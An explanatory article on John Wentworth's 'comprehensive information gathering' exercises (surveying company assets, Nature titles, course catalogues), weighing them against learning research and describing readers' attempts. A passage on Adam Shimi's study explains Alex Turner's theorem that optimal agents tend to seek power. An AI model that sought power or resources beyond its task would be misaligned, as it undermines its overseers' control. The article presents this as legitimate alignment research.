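# John Wentworth's exercises in comprehensive information gathering, and their use in entering alignment research

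## What are the exercises, and how is each one done?

Comprehensive information gathering is John Wentworth's name for going quickly through the whole of a large body of material to learn what it contains before studying any part closely. He described the practice in *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a short post published on the website LessWrong on 15 February 2020. He had done three such exercises: looking up what the largest US companies own, reading five years of titles in the scientific journal Nature, and reading a college's entire course catalogue. One such exercise, done on a single list or archive, is a survey.

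LessWrong is a public forum where members post essays on reasoning, science and artificial intelligence, and vote and comment on each other's work. Wentworth works in alignment research, a frequent topic there, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan (2022) introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction, which is roughly the question of which few facts about a complicated system still matter to someone far away from it. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth says he aims to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that researchers can read an AI system's internal concepts and find among them a good target for the system to pursue.

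Wentworth does not mention AI in the 2020 post, although it was already a common subject on LessWrong. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists two other posts from the same day about "inner alignment", the problem of whether an AI system ends up with the goals its training was supposed to give it. Wentworth connected surveys to alignment research in later posts, and other researchers also made the connection after 2020.

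### What the largest companies own

Economists describe capital goods as physical things such as machines and buildings. A saver's money reaches them through banks, funds, and companies that own shares and debts of other companies, and Wentworth wanted an intuitive sense of the physical things it ends up paying for. He started with accounting data on about 7,000 publicly traded US companies from Quantopian, a website where members of the public could write and test stock-trading programs. He sorted the companies by non-financial assets, meaning what a company owns apart from cash, loans, shares, and similar claims on other people. The top 100 held about half of the total.

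He then went through the annual reports of those 100 companies to see what capital assets each had. He searched for pictures and maps of the assets' locations and read up on anything he had not heard of. AT&T, for example, had $90 billion worth of "central offices", the buildings where a telephone company's lines meet its switching equipment. He also looked into the major oil basins, what goes into drilling a well, the routes of the railroads, who owns power plants and the grid, and why General Electric owned so many airplanes. He compared telephone, cable, satellite and cell networks to see how their technical differences affect the amount of capital each needs.

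Sorting the list makes the exercise feasible. Wentworth covered half the assets by reading the reports of 100 companies out of 7,000, or one in seventy. He does not say how long this took, but if each company took half an hour, the top 100 would take 50 hours. Covering the other half of the assets would mean reading about the remaining 6,900 companies, which would take 3,450 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

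Half of the assets by value may not include half of the kinds of asset, though. Small companies may own types of equipment that no large company does, and a reader who stops at number 100 will miss them. The list also doesn't fully answer the question of where capital ends up, because the accounts of publicly traded companies leave out roads, public schools, private houses and the property of unlisted firms.

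### Five years of Nature

For the Nature exercise, Wentworth read every title in five years of the journal's archive, and the abstracts of any papers that sounded new or interesting. He looked up an unfamiliar acronym only after it had come up a few times. The exercise took "maybe a week of evenings after work".

A list of papers has no column for size, so there is no equivalent of the top 100 companies, and no obvious way to pick out 1.4% of papers that would cover half of science. Sorting by number of citations would favour subjects that already get a lot of attention and push down the obscure ones that a newcomer is least likely to know about. So the way to save time is to spend very little of it on each item.

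If a week of evenings means 20 hours, a reader has about 18 seconds for each research paper in five years of *Nature*. *Trends of Papers Published from 2006 to 2010* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2012) counts 4,004 such papers over five years, or about 15.6 an issue. Wentworth does not say which five years he read, but the rate seems to have been fairly steady. Two issues from January 2017 have 16 research papers each in EconPapers' *Nature* listing, a free index of the journal's contents.

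Nature also prints news, commentary, letters and book reviews, and a reader who included these would have to go much faster. *Day of the week submission effect for accepted papers* (Boja, Herțeliu and colleagues, 2018) reports 18,462 items of all kinds for the seven years from 2010 to 2016, of which 6,092 were "citable", mostly research papers and reviews. The estimates below scale those totals down to five years and show the seconds available per title for three assumed total times.

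| What the reader goes through | Titles in five years | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Kim and colleagues) | 4,004 | 9 s | 18 s | 27 s |
| Citable items (Boja and colleagues) | about 4,350 | 8 s | 17 s | 25 s |
| Items of all kinds (Boja and colleagues) | about 13,190 | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s |

These figures have to cover the abstracts as well. If Wentworth spent 20 hours on research papers only, and each abstract took a minute, reading one abstract in ten would take nearly seven hours and leave 12 seconds per title. Reading one in four would take almost 17 hours and leave 3 seconds per title, with no time to look anything up. It therefore seems likely that he read well under a quarter of the abstracts.

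The rule about acronyms matters at this pace because it limits interruptions. If "a few times" means three, a term that occurs in one of every thousand titles will appear about four times in 4,004 titles, and the reader will typically look it up about three quarters of the way through. The reader never looks up a term that belongs to a single paper, so the effort goes to vocabulary that many papers share, which is the most useful for following the next paper. The drawback is that the reader will miss a new and important term that has appeared only once so far.

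By the end, Wentworth says, he could place the large majority of articles in context and could generally follow a typical conference talk in a number of fields. As an example, he gives the title "Novel tau filament fold in corticobasal degeneration", from a field he had not studied, which he guessed was about a neurodegenerative disease involving clumps of protein, probably Alzheimer's. He was right about the type of disease but not about Alzheimer's. According to *Tau Filament Self-Assembly and Structure*, a review of research on the protein tau, corticobasal degeneration is a separate neurodegenerative disease in which tau builds up in the brain, and some patients develop a dementia resembling Alzheimer's. *Cryo-EM structures of τ filaments from human brain* (Goedert, 2021) describes a four-layered tau fold 107 amino acids long in corticobasal degeneration, and a differently shaped fold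 of 79 amino acids in Alzheimer's. The guess is respectable for someone who had mostly read titles, but it is only one example, and Wentworth picked it himself.

### A course catalogue

For the catalogue exercise, Wentworth advises college students to read their college's entire course catalogue, search online for anything they have never heard of, and mark whatever sounds interesting. He estimates that it takes a few hours. His own college was small and specialized in science and engineering, so he suggests the MIT or Caltech catalogue for people who are at a very large university, at a college with little science, or not at college.

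He says such a catalogue might include microfluidics (moving fluids through very small channels), underactuated robotics (controlling robots that have fewer motors than ways to move), recursive macroeconomics and origami algorithms. A student who has never heard of these subjects wouldn't know to search for them, but can find them by browsing the catalogue.

With the catalogue, students look up an unfamiliar subject the first time it appears, sooner than they would for a term in Nature. Wentworth does not explain the difference, but it is probably justified. A catalogue may mention microfluidics only once, so a student who waited for the word to recur would never look it up. An unfamiliar course title also stands for a whole body of knowledge that someone thought worth teaching for a term, whereas an unfamiliar acronym in Nature may stand for one gene.

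### The common procedure

In the post's comments, a reader suggested that the exercises consist of surveying "what is out there" and then looking at the unfamiliar or interesting parts. Wentworth replied that this sounded right. The reader also noticed that the work on companies repeats this pattern, since the sorted list leads to annual reports and the reports lead to lists of assets.

The person doing the survey starts from a list that somebody else has compiled, because a list they drew up themselves could only contain things they already knew about. They either rank the entries and take the top of the ranking or skim all of them, and they use a rule fixed in advance to decide what deserves a closer look. The survey ends when they finish the list, or the chosen part of it, whether or not they feel they have understood the subject.

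A simple formula shows what these choices do to the cost. If the list has N entries, each entry takes t seconds, and the reader looks up k things at r seconds apiece, then the total time is roughly

N × t + k × r.

Wentworth cut N from 7,000 to 100 by ranking the companies, so he could spend a long time on each one. With Nature, he kept N in the thousands but cut t to seconds, and the rule about acronyms kept k down. The course catalogue was short enough that he didn't need to reduce N or t. One can also use the formula to judge a survey before starting it, since N is usually known and t can be measured on the first few pages. A list is a poor candidate if both N and t have to be large.

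### Two planned exercises, and which sources survive

Wentworth listed two more exercises that he planned to do but had not yet done. One was to read all of the CIA World Factbook, a reference work on the countries of the world, which he noted was available on paper for $11. The other was to go through all the known functions of the genes in a minimal organism, meaning one with close to the smallest set of genes that can sustain life. Such organisms have only a few hundred genes, but a reader without training in biology would presumably need far longer for each gene than for a title in Nature. Biologists have not worked out what every one of these genes does, so the exercise would not cover them all.

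The Factbook would have been about the same size as the Nature survey. Information Today's *The U.S. Central Intelligence Agency unexpectedly discontinued its long-standing CIA World Factbook* puts it at 258 countries and territories with two to three pages on each, or 516 to 774 pages. At an assumed two minutes a page, reading it would take about 17 to 26 hours.

Anyone who wants to try it now will have to work from an old copy. The CIA announced on 4 February 2026, in *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* (2026), that the publication had ended. It began with a classified edition in 1962 and had a public website from 1997. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agency gave no reason, though its director had earlier promised to end programs that did not advance its core missions. Willison (2026), in a blog entry with the same title as the announcement, found that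 the agency had removed the whole site, including the archive of past editions, and that every page now redirected to the announcement. The text is in the public domain, so anyone may republish it, and the Internet Archive has saved copies. Michigan Public's *The CIA World Factbook is dead* (2026) shows a page from one, as the site looked in January 2026.

Quantopian closed sooner. eFinancialCareers' *Howls of pain as quant site 'unexpectedly' shuts down* (2020) quotes the Quantopian founder's notice that the community platform would come down on 14 November 2020, nine months after Wentworth's post. A co-founder's account published by Robinhood (2021), a stock-trading company, confirms that Robinhood bought the business in 2020. The closure affects only the step of sorting the 7,000 companies. US public companies still have to file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission,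 which puts them online for free, so a reader who can get a ranking by assets from another data service can do the rest much as Wentworth did.

The Nature exercise is the easiest to repeat. EconPapers lists the journal's titles issue by issue from 1997 to 2026, and Boja and colleagues point out that even journals that charge for their papers show the abstracts for free.

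## Why should a broad survey be worth the time, and do the reasons hold?

Wentworth gives seven reasons for spending evenings on lists of companies, papers and courses, most of them in a sentence or two. A survey turns up unknown unknowns, things a person would never think to look up because they don't know they exist. It makes the reader look at large slices of the world. It puts hours into fields where they still teach a lot, since each further hour in a field teaches less than the one before. It gives a rough sense of where other people put their money and effort, its biases differ from those of the reader's usual sources, and it is fun for the curious. Most important, he says, each exercise was a one-time effort with lasting value.

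Wentworth's only evidence is his own experience. *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering* starts from the exercises he had found most valuable over the years and notes what they had in common, so it would have left out any survey that taught him nothing. Psychologists and education researchers have tested several of the assumptions behind his reasons, but not on people who spent a week reading titles.

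### Not noticing what is missing

The argument from unknown unknowns assumes that people don't notice the gaps in what they know. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher tested this in *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024) with 1,261 people in the United States. Everyone read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side.

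People with half the information rated it as adequate as the control group rated theirs, with an average difference of 0.00. They felt just as competent to decide and were slightly more confident in their recommendation. But those who had read only the case for merging recommended it 33 percentage points more often than the control group, and those who had read only the case against recommended it 32 points less often.

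So feeling well informed is a poor guide to when one should go and look. A fixed list avoids this problem because readers work through it whether or not they feel ignorant. This also seems to be the useful part of Wentworth's second reason, which he illustrates with the image of trying to map a city from a room with the shades drawn. Nobody disputes that one has to look, but a survey adds a commitment to finish. Without that commitment, readers tend to skip whatever seems irrelevant, and they can't yet judge relevance.

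Gehlbach and colleagues then gave some of the half-informed participants the missing arguments, and about a third of them changed their recommendation. But the researchers knew exactly what was missing, whereas someone reading 4,000 titles has to pick out the few facts that matter to them from thousands that don't.

The list may also have gaps. In *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, a 2021 LessWrong post, Wentworth writes that many of the most generally useful techniques either don't appear in a course catalogue or appear only within more specialized courses. A student could therefore read every entry without learning that these techniques exist.

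Wentworth claims only that a broad survey replaces the reader's usual selection biases with different ones, which are systematic enough to guess at. This holds up fairly well. Nature's editors choose papers that they think will interest scientists in many fields, so a reader can expect too few failed experiments and too little routine work. It is much harder to say what is missing from a mixture of friends' recommendations, news feeds and half-remembered classes.

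The same bias weakens the claim about effort, at least for Nature. The journal prints about 16 research papers an issue whatever scientists elsewhere are doing, so a topic's share of the titles reflects the editors' taste as well as the amount of work. One paper may also represent a summer's work by two people or ten years' work by a large team. The company accounts are a better guide, because they measure assets in dollars. A reader of the 2021 post suggested using this kind of knowledge on unsolved problems, by working out how other people have probably attacked them and avoiding those approaches, because somebody would already have succeeded if they worked. A rough picture of what others have tried would be enough for this.

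### The first ten hours and the next ninety

Wentworth illustrates decreasing returns with classes, where the first one in physics or computer science teaches much more than the eighth. Whether this favours breadth depends on assumptions he leaves unstated. Suppose, in an example that is not his, that n hours in a field are worth ln(1 + n), which rises more and more slowly, and that the values of different fields add up. Ten fields at 10 hours each are then worth 10 × ln(11), or about 24, while one field at 100 hours is worth ln(101), or about 4.6. But if fewer than 80 hours in a field are worth nothing, the ten fields are worth nothing and the single field, still worth 4.6, is the better choice.

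The table adds some intermediate cases. If the first c hours in a field teach nothing, the value of n hours becomes ln(1 + n − c).

| Assumption | Ten fields, 10 hours each | One field, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour counts | 24.0 | 4.6 |
| The first 5 hours in a field teach nothing | 17.9 | 4.6 |
| The first 9 hours in a field teach nothing | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Nothing counts below 80 hours | 0 | 4.6 |
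| Only the person's best field counts | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Breadth is still better than depth after a slow start, even if nine of every ten hours are wasted. It is worse when the threshold is high, or when a person needs to be very good at one thing, because the values of the other nine fields then can't be added together. The simple version of the argument also implies, implausibly, that nobody should ever spend a second hour on any field. Under it, a hundred fields at one hour each would be worth 69, and dividing the time more thinly would be worth even more.

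The argument therefore turns on what the knowledge is for. *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand* distinguishes six uses:

- having a skill or tool to use directly, such as programming
- knowing a system's inner workings well enough to handle problems unlike any seen before
- thinking about a system at a high level, for example to make rough numerical estimates
- uncovering unknown unknowns
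- learning a field's jargon and common assumptions
- telling experts from non-experts

Wentworth says that skills and tools need in-depth practice, while unknown unknowns need only a quick first pass. For rough estimates, a quick pass is enough for someone with the right general background, but other people need more. He doesn't say how much depth the other three need. Jargon probably needs little more than a quick pass, given what he reports about following conference talks, while inner workings probably need much more depth.

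His example of a quick pass being useful is Proset, a card game. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player looks for a group of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. Writing the cards as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each colour and a column for each card, turns the puzzle into a standard exercise in linear algebra. Anyone can look up the method, but the hard step is noticing that it applies.

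This supports shallow learning only up to a point, because Wentworth also says that noticing takes its own kind of practice. He recommends keeping 10 or 20 unsolved problems in mind and trying each new technique on them. When he first studied linear algebra, he tried it on the financial markets and on factoring large integers, and he says experiences like these let him recognize the problem in Proset. A student who had only seen "linear algebra" in a catalogue would have known the tool existed but probably wouldn't have thought to use it.

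### Problems nobody knows how to frame

The 2021 post is about problems such as fusion power, cancer and artificial neural networks, where Wentworth thinks specialists' methods are not enough. He expects such problems to need a new paradigm, a shared way of framing questions and judging answers. A field is preparadigmatic when its researchers do not yet share one. Broad study looks more attractive in such a field because nobody can say in advance which outside subject will supply the missing idea, and more training in the field's own methods would mostly repeat what has already failed.

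Two readers raised doubts in the comments. One pointed out that Proset is a well-defined puzzle, while the pioneers of computer science faced questions more like "what is a computation?" Recognizing where a specific technique applies seems less useful when the question itself is unclear. Wentworth agreed that formulating problems deserved more emphasis, but replied that people learn to do it by working on many problems they don't understand, and especially by looking for a bottleneck that several of them share, meaning a subproblem that holds up progress on each. He says this kind of thinking first led him to his work on abstraction. This is a good answer, but it supports working on many problems, and surveys help with that only by supplying the problems.

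The other reader suggested that problems like fusion and cancer remain unsolved because experiments on them are extremely expensive and sometimes unethical. To the extent that this is right, reading can't supply the missing information.

### Experiments on breadth and depth

People seem to know when to choose breadth over depth, at least in a simple game. Vidal, Soto-Faraco and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, gave participants between 2 and 32 coins. Each coin bought one apricot from a supplier of unknown quality. After seeing which apricots were good, they chose one supplier for an order of 100. With two or three coins, participants spent nearly every coin on a different supplier. With the largest budgets, they tried about 0.4 suppliers per coin and used the rest of the coins to test the same suppliers again. Both patterns are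 close to the mathematically best strategy.

When good suppliers were rare, the best strategy was to spread coins across more suppliers, but participants spread theirs across too few. This favours Wentworth's argument, because useful ideas are probably rare among the papers in a journal, and readers may make the same mistake. The comparison is loose, however, because the game rewarded only finding the best supplier and every apricot was equally easy to judge, whereas a reader may learn nothing from a title in an unfamiliar field.

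Evidence from schools points towards depth. *Depth Versus Breadth*, a study by Marc Schwartz, Philip Sadler, Gerhard Sonnert and Robert Tai, covered 8,310 students in introductory science courses at 55 randomly chosen US colleges and universities. Students who had spent a month or longer on at least one major topic in high school earned higher college grades. Students whose high-school course had covered all the major topics had no advantage in chemistry or physics, and did significantly worse in biology.

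Cavanagh (2009), in *‘Depth’ Matters in High School Science Studies*, reports that physics students who had experienced depth without breadth performed as if they had two-thirds of a year more preparation than those who had experienced breadth without depth. The gain in chemistry was about a quarter of a year. In biology, an emphasis on breadth was equivalent to about half a year less preparation.

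The researchers adjusted for family background, ability in mathematics and English, and how demanding the school course was, but they didn't assign students to courses, and they relied on students' memories of what they had covered. The study is also very different from Wentworth's exercise. Breadth in the study meant more topics within one subject, in class time that could have gone to depth, and the outcome was a grade in that same subject. Wentworth skimmed many subjects in his evenings and wasn't preparing for an exam in any of them.

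Wentworth doesn't claim that skimming a field makes it easier to study later, and the study is evidence against that claim. So is *A Familiar(ity) Problem*, which looks at how well students answered questions on material they had met in prerequisite courses. They scored higher only when the material was "very familiar", not when it was merely familiar, and a title read for 18 seconds is unlikely to become even familiar.

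### Feeling informed after a survey

Wentworth judged his Nature survey by his own sense of what it had taught him, including that he could now ask researchers questions that weren't too embarrassing. Two papers give some reason to distrust this kind of self-assessment. In 2015 Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments in which searching online led people to count information on the internet as part of their own knowledge. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four more experiments, in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching.

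The effect matters partly because people who search can learn less than people who read the information directly. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz by either searching online or reading the same information directly. Over five experiments, the searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

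Most of a survey resembles the condition without searching, because the reader goes down a ready-made list. They search when they look up an acronym or a course title. If the results carry over, the reader should be most suspicious of their sense of knowing the things they looked up, which are also the things they are most likely to mention to other people.

To explain the school results, Sadler suggested to Cavanagh that mastering one topic gives students a "yardstick for comprehension", because they find out how much time and effort it takes to understand something. Wentworth had been through a science and engineering college before he read five years of Nature. A first-year student who starts with the survey may have no such yardstick, and may mistake recognizing a word for understanding it.

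*Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* proposes exercises such as putting an abstract into plain words, explaining why a paper matters, and naming the search terms for a problem described in everyday language. Someone could easily check whether a survey helped by trying a few of these before and after it and having a specialist mark the answers. Wentworth says he made up the exercises and has never used them much himself. His guess about the tau paper was an informal test of the same kind.

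### How much lasts

Forgetting is the obvious threat to any lasting benefit from one-time study. *The Effect of Passive and Active Education Methods Applied in Repetition Activities* describes how people usually forget a lot at first and then less and less, both with meaningful knowledge and with the nonsense words used in the earliest experiments. A survey of doctors in training, *Long-Term Knowledge Retention of Biochemistry Among Medical Students in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, cites a 1998 finding that students lost about a third of their unused knowledge within one year and about half within two.

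McKee and Orlov (2025), in *As time goes by*, found smaller losses among Cornell students retested after courses in microeconomics. After a year, introductory students had lost an average of 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the cohort, from scores of 55 to 60%. Intermediate students lost 7 to 11 points over 1.5 to 2.5 years. Between a quarter and a half of the students took part in each follow-up, so the true losses may be larger.

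These students had attended a full course with problem sets and exams, and most took further economics courses afterwards, whereas someone who reads a title once gets no such practice. Still, two details are mildly encouraging for Wentworth. Students retained the introductory material better than the intermediate, which McKee and Orlov attribute partly to later reinforcement and partly to its being less technical. They also describe an earlier study of 92 students, who were better at recognizing a concept in a scenario than at recalling its definition. Recognition is mostly what a reader needs from a survey, because someone who remembers only that microfluidics exists can still look it up.

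How long a survey stays useful also depends on the list. Railroads and oil basins stay where they are, so the company survey should age slowly, though it was Wentworth's most recent exercise and he had had the least time to see how useful it was. Nature publishes about 800 research papers a year, so anyone who wants to keep placing new articles in context will have to return to it now and then.

### If surveys are so cheap, why do so few people make them?

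A commenter who had done similar reading asked this question under the 2020 post. Wentworth replied that he had considered including a paragraph on it. He said that these exercises would have cost far more before the internet, and that people hadn't had much time to work out how to get value from it, so he expected the practice to spread.

This explains the company survey, which would once have meant writing away for 100 annual reports. It doesn't explain the course catalogue, because colleges printed catalogues long before they had websites, and a student could have read one in the same few hours. Another commenter suggests that many people aren't intellectuals and that many intellectuals prefer to specialize, which may be a better explanation.

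Enjoyment is probably a more important reason than its place near the end of Wentworth's list suggests. He says the exercises are fun for people with a curious streak, who can do a survey in time they would otherwise spend on entertainment rather than study. The comparison with 100 hours in one field then doesn't apply, because they wouldn't have spent those hours studying that field anyway. For people who find the reading dull, a survey does take time from study, and they are likely to give up before finishing it.

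A third commenter objected that there are too many possible topics. Someone could cover the leaders of an obscure country in some era in a week or an afternoon, but the commenter asked why they should choose that country and era, and how long it would take to learn as much about every country over the whole twentieth century. At an assumed four hours each, the 258 countries and territories in the World Factbook would take 1,032 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, for politics alone.

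The reply was that patterns begin to repeat. Someone reading about the federalization of Chinese law will notice that it resembles German unification with a few key differences. Large modern countries have formed their legal systems in only a few main ways, with rare outliers such as the Ottoman system. If so, each new topic takes less effort to learn than the last. But someone reading quickly will have trouble judging whether the key differences are small, and the reply doesn't address where to start.

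The objection is less of a problem for Wentworth's own exercises than for the commenters' examples. A course catalogue is a list of topics, so reading it is a way to choose among them. *Breadth vs. Depth*, an economist's model of when students should specialize, treats help with this kind of choice as the main benefit of breadth. In the model, students who take courses in several fields get noisy signals of which one suits them. Specializing later gives them a better idea of which field to choose, but less time to build skill in it. Reading a catalogue for a few hours takes almost none of that time, although a course title must be a much noisier signal than a course.

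## What happened when other people tried it?

LessWrong's moderators curated Wentworth's post, meaning they highlighted it for other readers. The moderator who announced it liked posts that suggest concrete exercises and hoped members would do more such projects. The moderator wrote that people do many reasoning exercises by themselves, but a survey often leads to a blog post that is useful to others and reminds them to try one too.

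Few other people seem to have tried the exercises. By July 2026, GreaterWrong's copy of *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering* listed twelve posts and comments that linked to it. Only one, by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, is titled as an exercise of this kind. Others may have made surveys without linking to Wentworth's post, or without writing anything, which the moderator also thought valuable.

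The post was later included in LessWrong's 2020 Review, in which members reviewed that year's posts and voted on which had made a significant intellectual contribution. One reviewer praised its curiosity and scholarship, and imagined that posts like it would feature prominently in a workbook or curriculum with problem sets. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, members nominated 400 posts, of which 121 received a review and went on to the final vote. Wentworth's post was one of the 121. It was probably not one of the favourites, since *2020 Review Article*, a summary of the posts that had drawn enough votes, covers more than a dozen of his posts from that year but omits this one.

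Neither the moderator nor the reviewer reported having made a survey. Several commenters did.

### Surveys that readers reported

One commenter had gone through all the archived publications of the high-IQ societies, most of the research behind official guidelines on vitamins and minerals, and much of what the forecasting community had published. They also interviewed four "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The commenter also skimmed several textbooks on knowledge representation, the part of AI that deals with storing facts in a form a program can reason with, and spot-checked their understanding. They said this gave them a much better overview of earlier practical work in AI.

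Their list also includes the nine-page paper that introduced Bitcoin. They thought that reading it made them better informed than over 99% of people. One short paper is not a survey, but the example shows how little time it can take to read the original source on a subject that most people know only second-hand.

Another reader got "huge mileage" out of making a one-page timeline of 1600 to 1800, which shows, for instance, what else was happening when the first academic journals appeared. This reader had picked out books for more timelines but admitted that they were a low priority. They also recommended reading through Cochrane and Campbell reviews, which combine the results of many studies on a medical or social question and include readable summaries.

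Making a timeline takes more work than reading titles, because it requires deciding which events matter and where each one goes. That work may help people who recognize the material but don't know it well enough to use it. They can also consult the timeline after they forget the details.

These reports are encouraging, but the commenters describe what they gained in a few words at most and don't say how many hours they spent. Someone who gave up on a survey, or finished one and learned little, had less reason to comment. Most of the examples are also narrower than Wentworth's, since a person who reads the forecasting literature has already decided that forecasting is worth learning about.

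One reader planned a broader exercise. They kept switching between areas of mathematics without finishing a textbook, and they wanted an overview of the whole subject to gain more tools for making vague ideas precise. They planned to start from Wikipedia's page on areas of mathematics and learn each area's history, objects of study and fundamental theorems. They said this was the first plan they had imagined for the problem that sounded both fun and likely to work.

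Learning the fundamental theorems of 50 areas would take much longer than the Nature survey, because each theorem takes more than 18 seconds to understand. At an assumed five hours per area, it would take 250 hours. A quicker version would start with only the objects each area studies, then cover the theorems only in areas that look useful.

### A month on one researcher's work

Shimi gave a much more detailed account in *April 2021 Deep Dive*. He wrote that he knew very little about a staggering number of topics that would help his research, and that he found it hard to study any of them for long because he always felt he needed to learn 20 others. So he began studying one topic a month, because a month was short enough for him to stay roughly on track and long enough to learn something. He spent April on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models such as GPT-3.

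In May he studied the work of Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. He described the month in *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, published on 23 June 2021, where he replaced his own name for these projects, "deep dives", with Wentworth's. He wanted to learn enough to discuss the work constructively and follow Turner's later work. He read the latest draft of Turner's paper on power-seeking and reread *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts. He studied the theorems in detail but skipped nearly all the proofs. He sent Turner questions as he went, then checked his understanding in calls, where Turner corrected his mistakes.

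In the power-seeking paper, Turner asks whether a highly competent agent will tend to seek power whatever its goal is. He models the agent's world as a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Roughly, the power of a state is how much reward an agent starting there could earn, averaged over many possible reward functions. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads on average to states with more power.

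In a small example that is not Turner's, an agent can turn left into room A and stay there, or turn right into a corridor and then choose between rooms B and C. Each room has a random reward between 0 and 1, and only the final room counts. Turning left is worth 1/2 on average, while turning right is worth 2/3 because the agent can choose the better of two rooms, so the corridor has more power.

The paper's main result does not depend on rewards being random in this particular way. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. Turning left is best in the two cases where A gets the 3, and turning right is best in the other four. Turner's theorem extends this to any world where each outcome available on one side has a counterpart on the other, and the other side has additional outcomes. If the rewards are uncertain, power-seeking is optimal with a probability of at least one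 half for at least half of the ways of reassigning them among the states.

Shimi was also interested in the conjecture that this proportion rises as the difference in the number of options grows. It does in the example: with ten rooms on the right and one on the left, turning right would be best in ten cases out of eleven. The theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly, and Shimi wanted to ask the same question about agents that pursue goals competently but imperfectly.

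He counted this half of the month as a success. He could explain the core of the result and why it was interesting. When Turner sent him a new result, about what happens when simpler reward functions are more likely, he followed it well enough to give feedback. He had wrongly assumed, from reading the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, that Turner mainly studied ways to limit an AI system's impact on the world. He found Turner's work on power-seeking more exciting.

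Shimi got much less from rereading *Reframing Impact*, a series that explains attainable utility preservation, a method that discourages an AI system from changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. He still thought the idea valuable, but it was less relevant to his own research, and he had taken most of the insight from the series the first time. His main discovery was a post he had not read before, on how to allow a system enough impact to be useful while keeping the benefit of limiting it. He thought he might have done better to look for other angles on the method.

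His write-up also mistakenly limited the theorem to "well-behaved" distributions of reward functions. Turner replied in the comments that the results about which actions are optimal apply to every distribution. Only the results that quantify a state's power require rewards to stay within fixed bounds, because otherwise the average might not exist. Turner added that the paper was unclear on this point and mentioned it only in a footnote. Shimi made this small mistake despite a month of study and calls with the paper's author, and it came to light because he published a summary.

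Shimi spent a month on one paper and one series of posts by the same author, a much narrower project than any of Wentworth's exercises. His success is therefore better evidence for careful reading with the author available to help than for skimming a whole field. Like Wentworth, he did not try to master the material. But his check was stronger than Wentworth's, because he tested his understanding on the author, the person most likely to notice if it was wrong.

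### The apprenticeship

In June 2021 Wentworth assigned a survey to his apprentice, Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Aysajan had written a LessWrong post asking whether anyone would take him on as an apprentice. Wentworth set out the plan in *The Apprentice Experiment*.

The purpose was to train a specialist in problems nobody understands yet. Wentworth hoped that such specialists would eventually make breakthroughs on alignment, ageing and fusion energy, among other things. The projects were not meant to be mainly about alignment, because he considered it a difficult area to practise in, and it lacks good ways for researchers to tell whether they are making progress.

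Wentworth preferred training to hiring because hiring gets harder much faster as the number of required skills grows. If one person in ten has each of five skills, and the skills are independent, an employer would have to test about 100,000 people to find one who has all five. Teaching all five should take only about five times as long as teaching one, provided learning one doesn't make another harder. Wentworth also thought people pick up many research skills by watching an expert, who may not notice using them or be able to explain them.

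Aysajan's first project outside formal study was to read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and all the course descriptions in either the MIT or the Caltech catalogue. The lists were meant to help him choose about 10 to 20 hard problems to drive his later projects. He and Wentworth also looked for problems by asking what science-fiction technologies or magic powers he would like. Alongside this, they did writing exercises and discussed how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, a research problem Aysajan was already working on.

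Wentworth set no outcome measure. He expected success to be "quite obvious" and saw no need to invent proxies that would miss what he cared about. That is understandable for a skill so hard to define, but it made a modest benefit hard to detect. With one apprentice doing many things at once, even a clear success would have been hard to attribute to the survey. Wentworth did worry about how the apprentice was chosen. He had planned to pick at random from a short list of suitable people, and somebody bold enough to advertise for a mentor might not be typical.

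When a reader later asked how it had gone, Wentworth replied in 2022, after he had also taught in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The aim had been to get Aysajan into a regular cycle of practice on hard problems, but Wentworth didn't think the cycle "ever really properly got going". He thought he had given Aysajan too much freedom over what to work on and should have assigned problems, especially at the start. Early on, they had spent a lot of time on choosing problems, which should have come later. They had also covered technical material before Aysajan had practised thinking of a typical concrete example for each abstract idea. Wentworth realized only late that Aysajan lacked this skill, which he now believed greatly increases what people get out of technical study. He had also come to think that people stay much more focused when about three of them work together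 nearly full time, in one room and on the same problems.

In the retrospective, Wentworth doesn't assess the survey itself, or say whether Aysajan finished the lists or what he learned from them. But two of the criticisms apply to it indirectly. Aysajan read the lists of unsolved problems partly to choose what to work on, a choice Wentworth would now postpone. And if concrete examples make technical study more productive, someone who hasn't learned to think of them may also get less from a catalogue, where most entries are a few lines of abstract description. Both points suggest that a beginner could do a survey too early, though they don't count against surveys in general.

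### What later posts do with the exercises

Parker Conley's *The Best Reference Works for Every Subject* (2025) collects lists and overviews that people could use to survey a subject. It links to timelines, maps, syllabi, encyclopedias and classification systems in subjects from religion to urban planning, and recommends Wentworth's post as further reading on the benefits of engaging with fields broadly.

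One commenter called the collection garbage, complaining, for example, that the section on meditation listed places to meditate but no books on how to do it. Conley agreed that nobody can learn a subject from reference works alone, and used Wentworth's exercises to explain what else such works are good for. Someone who has already decided to meditate needs instructions, while a survey is for people who are still finding out what is available.

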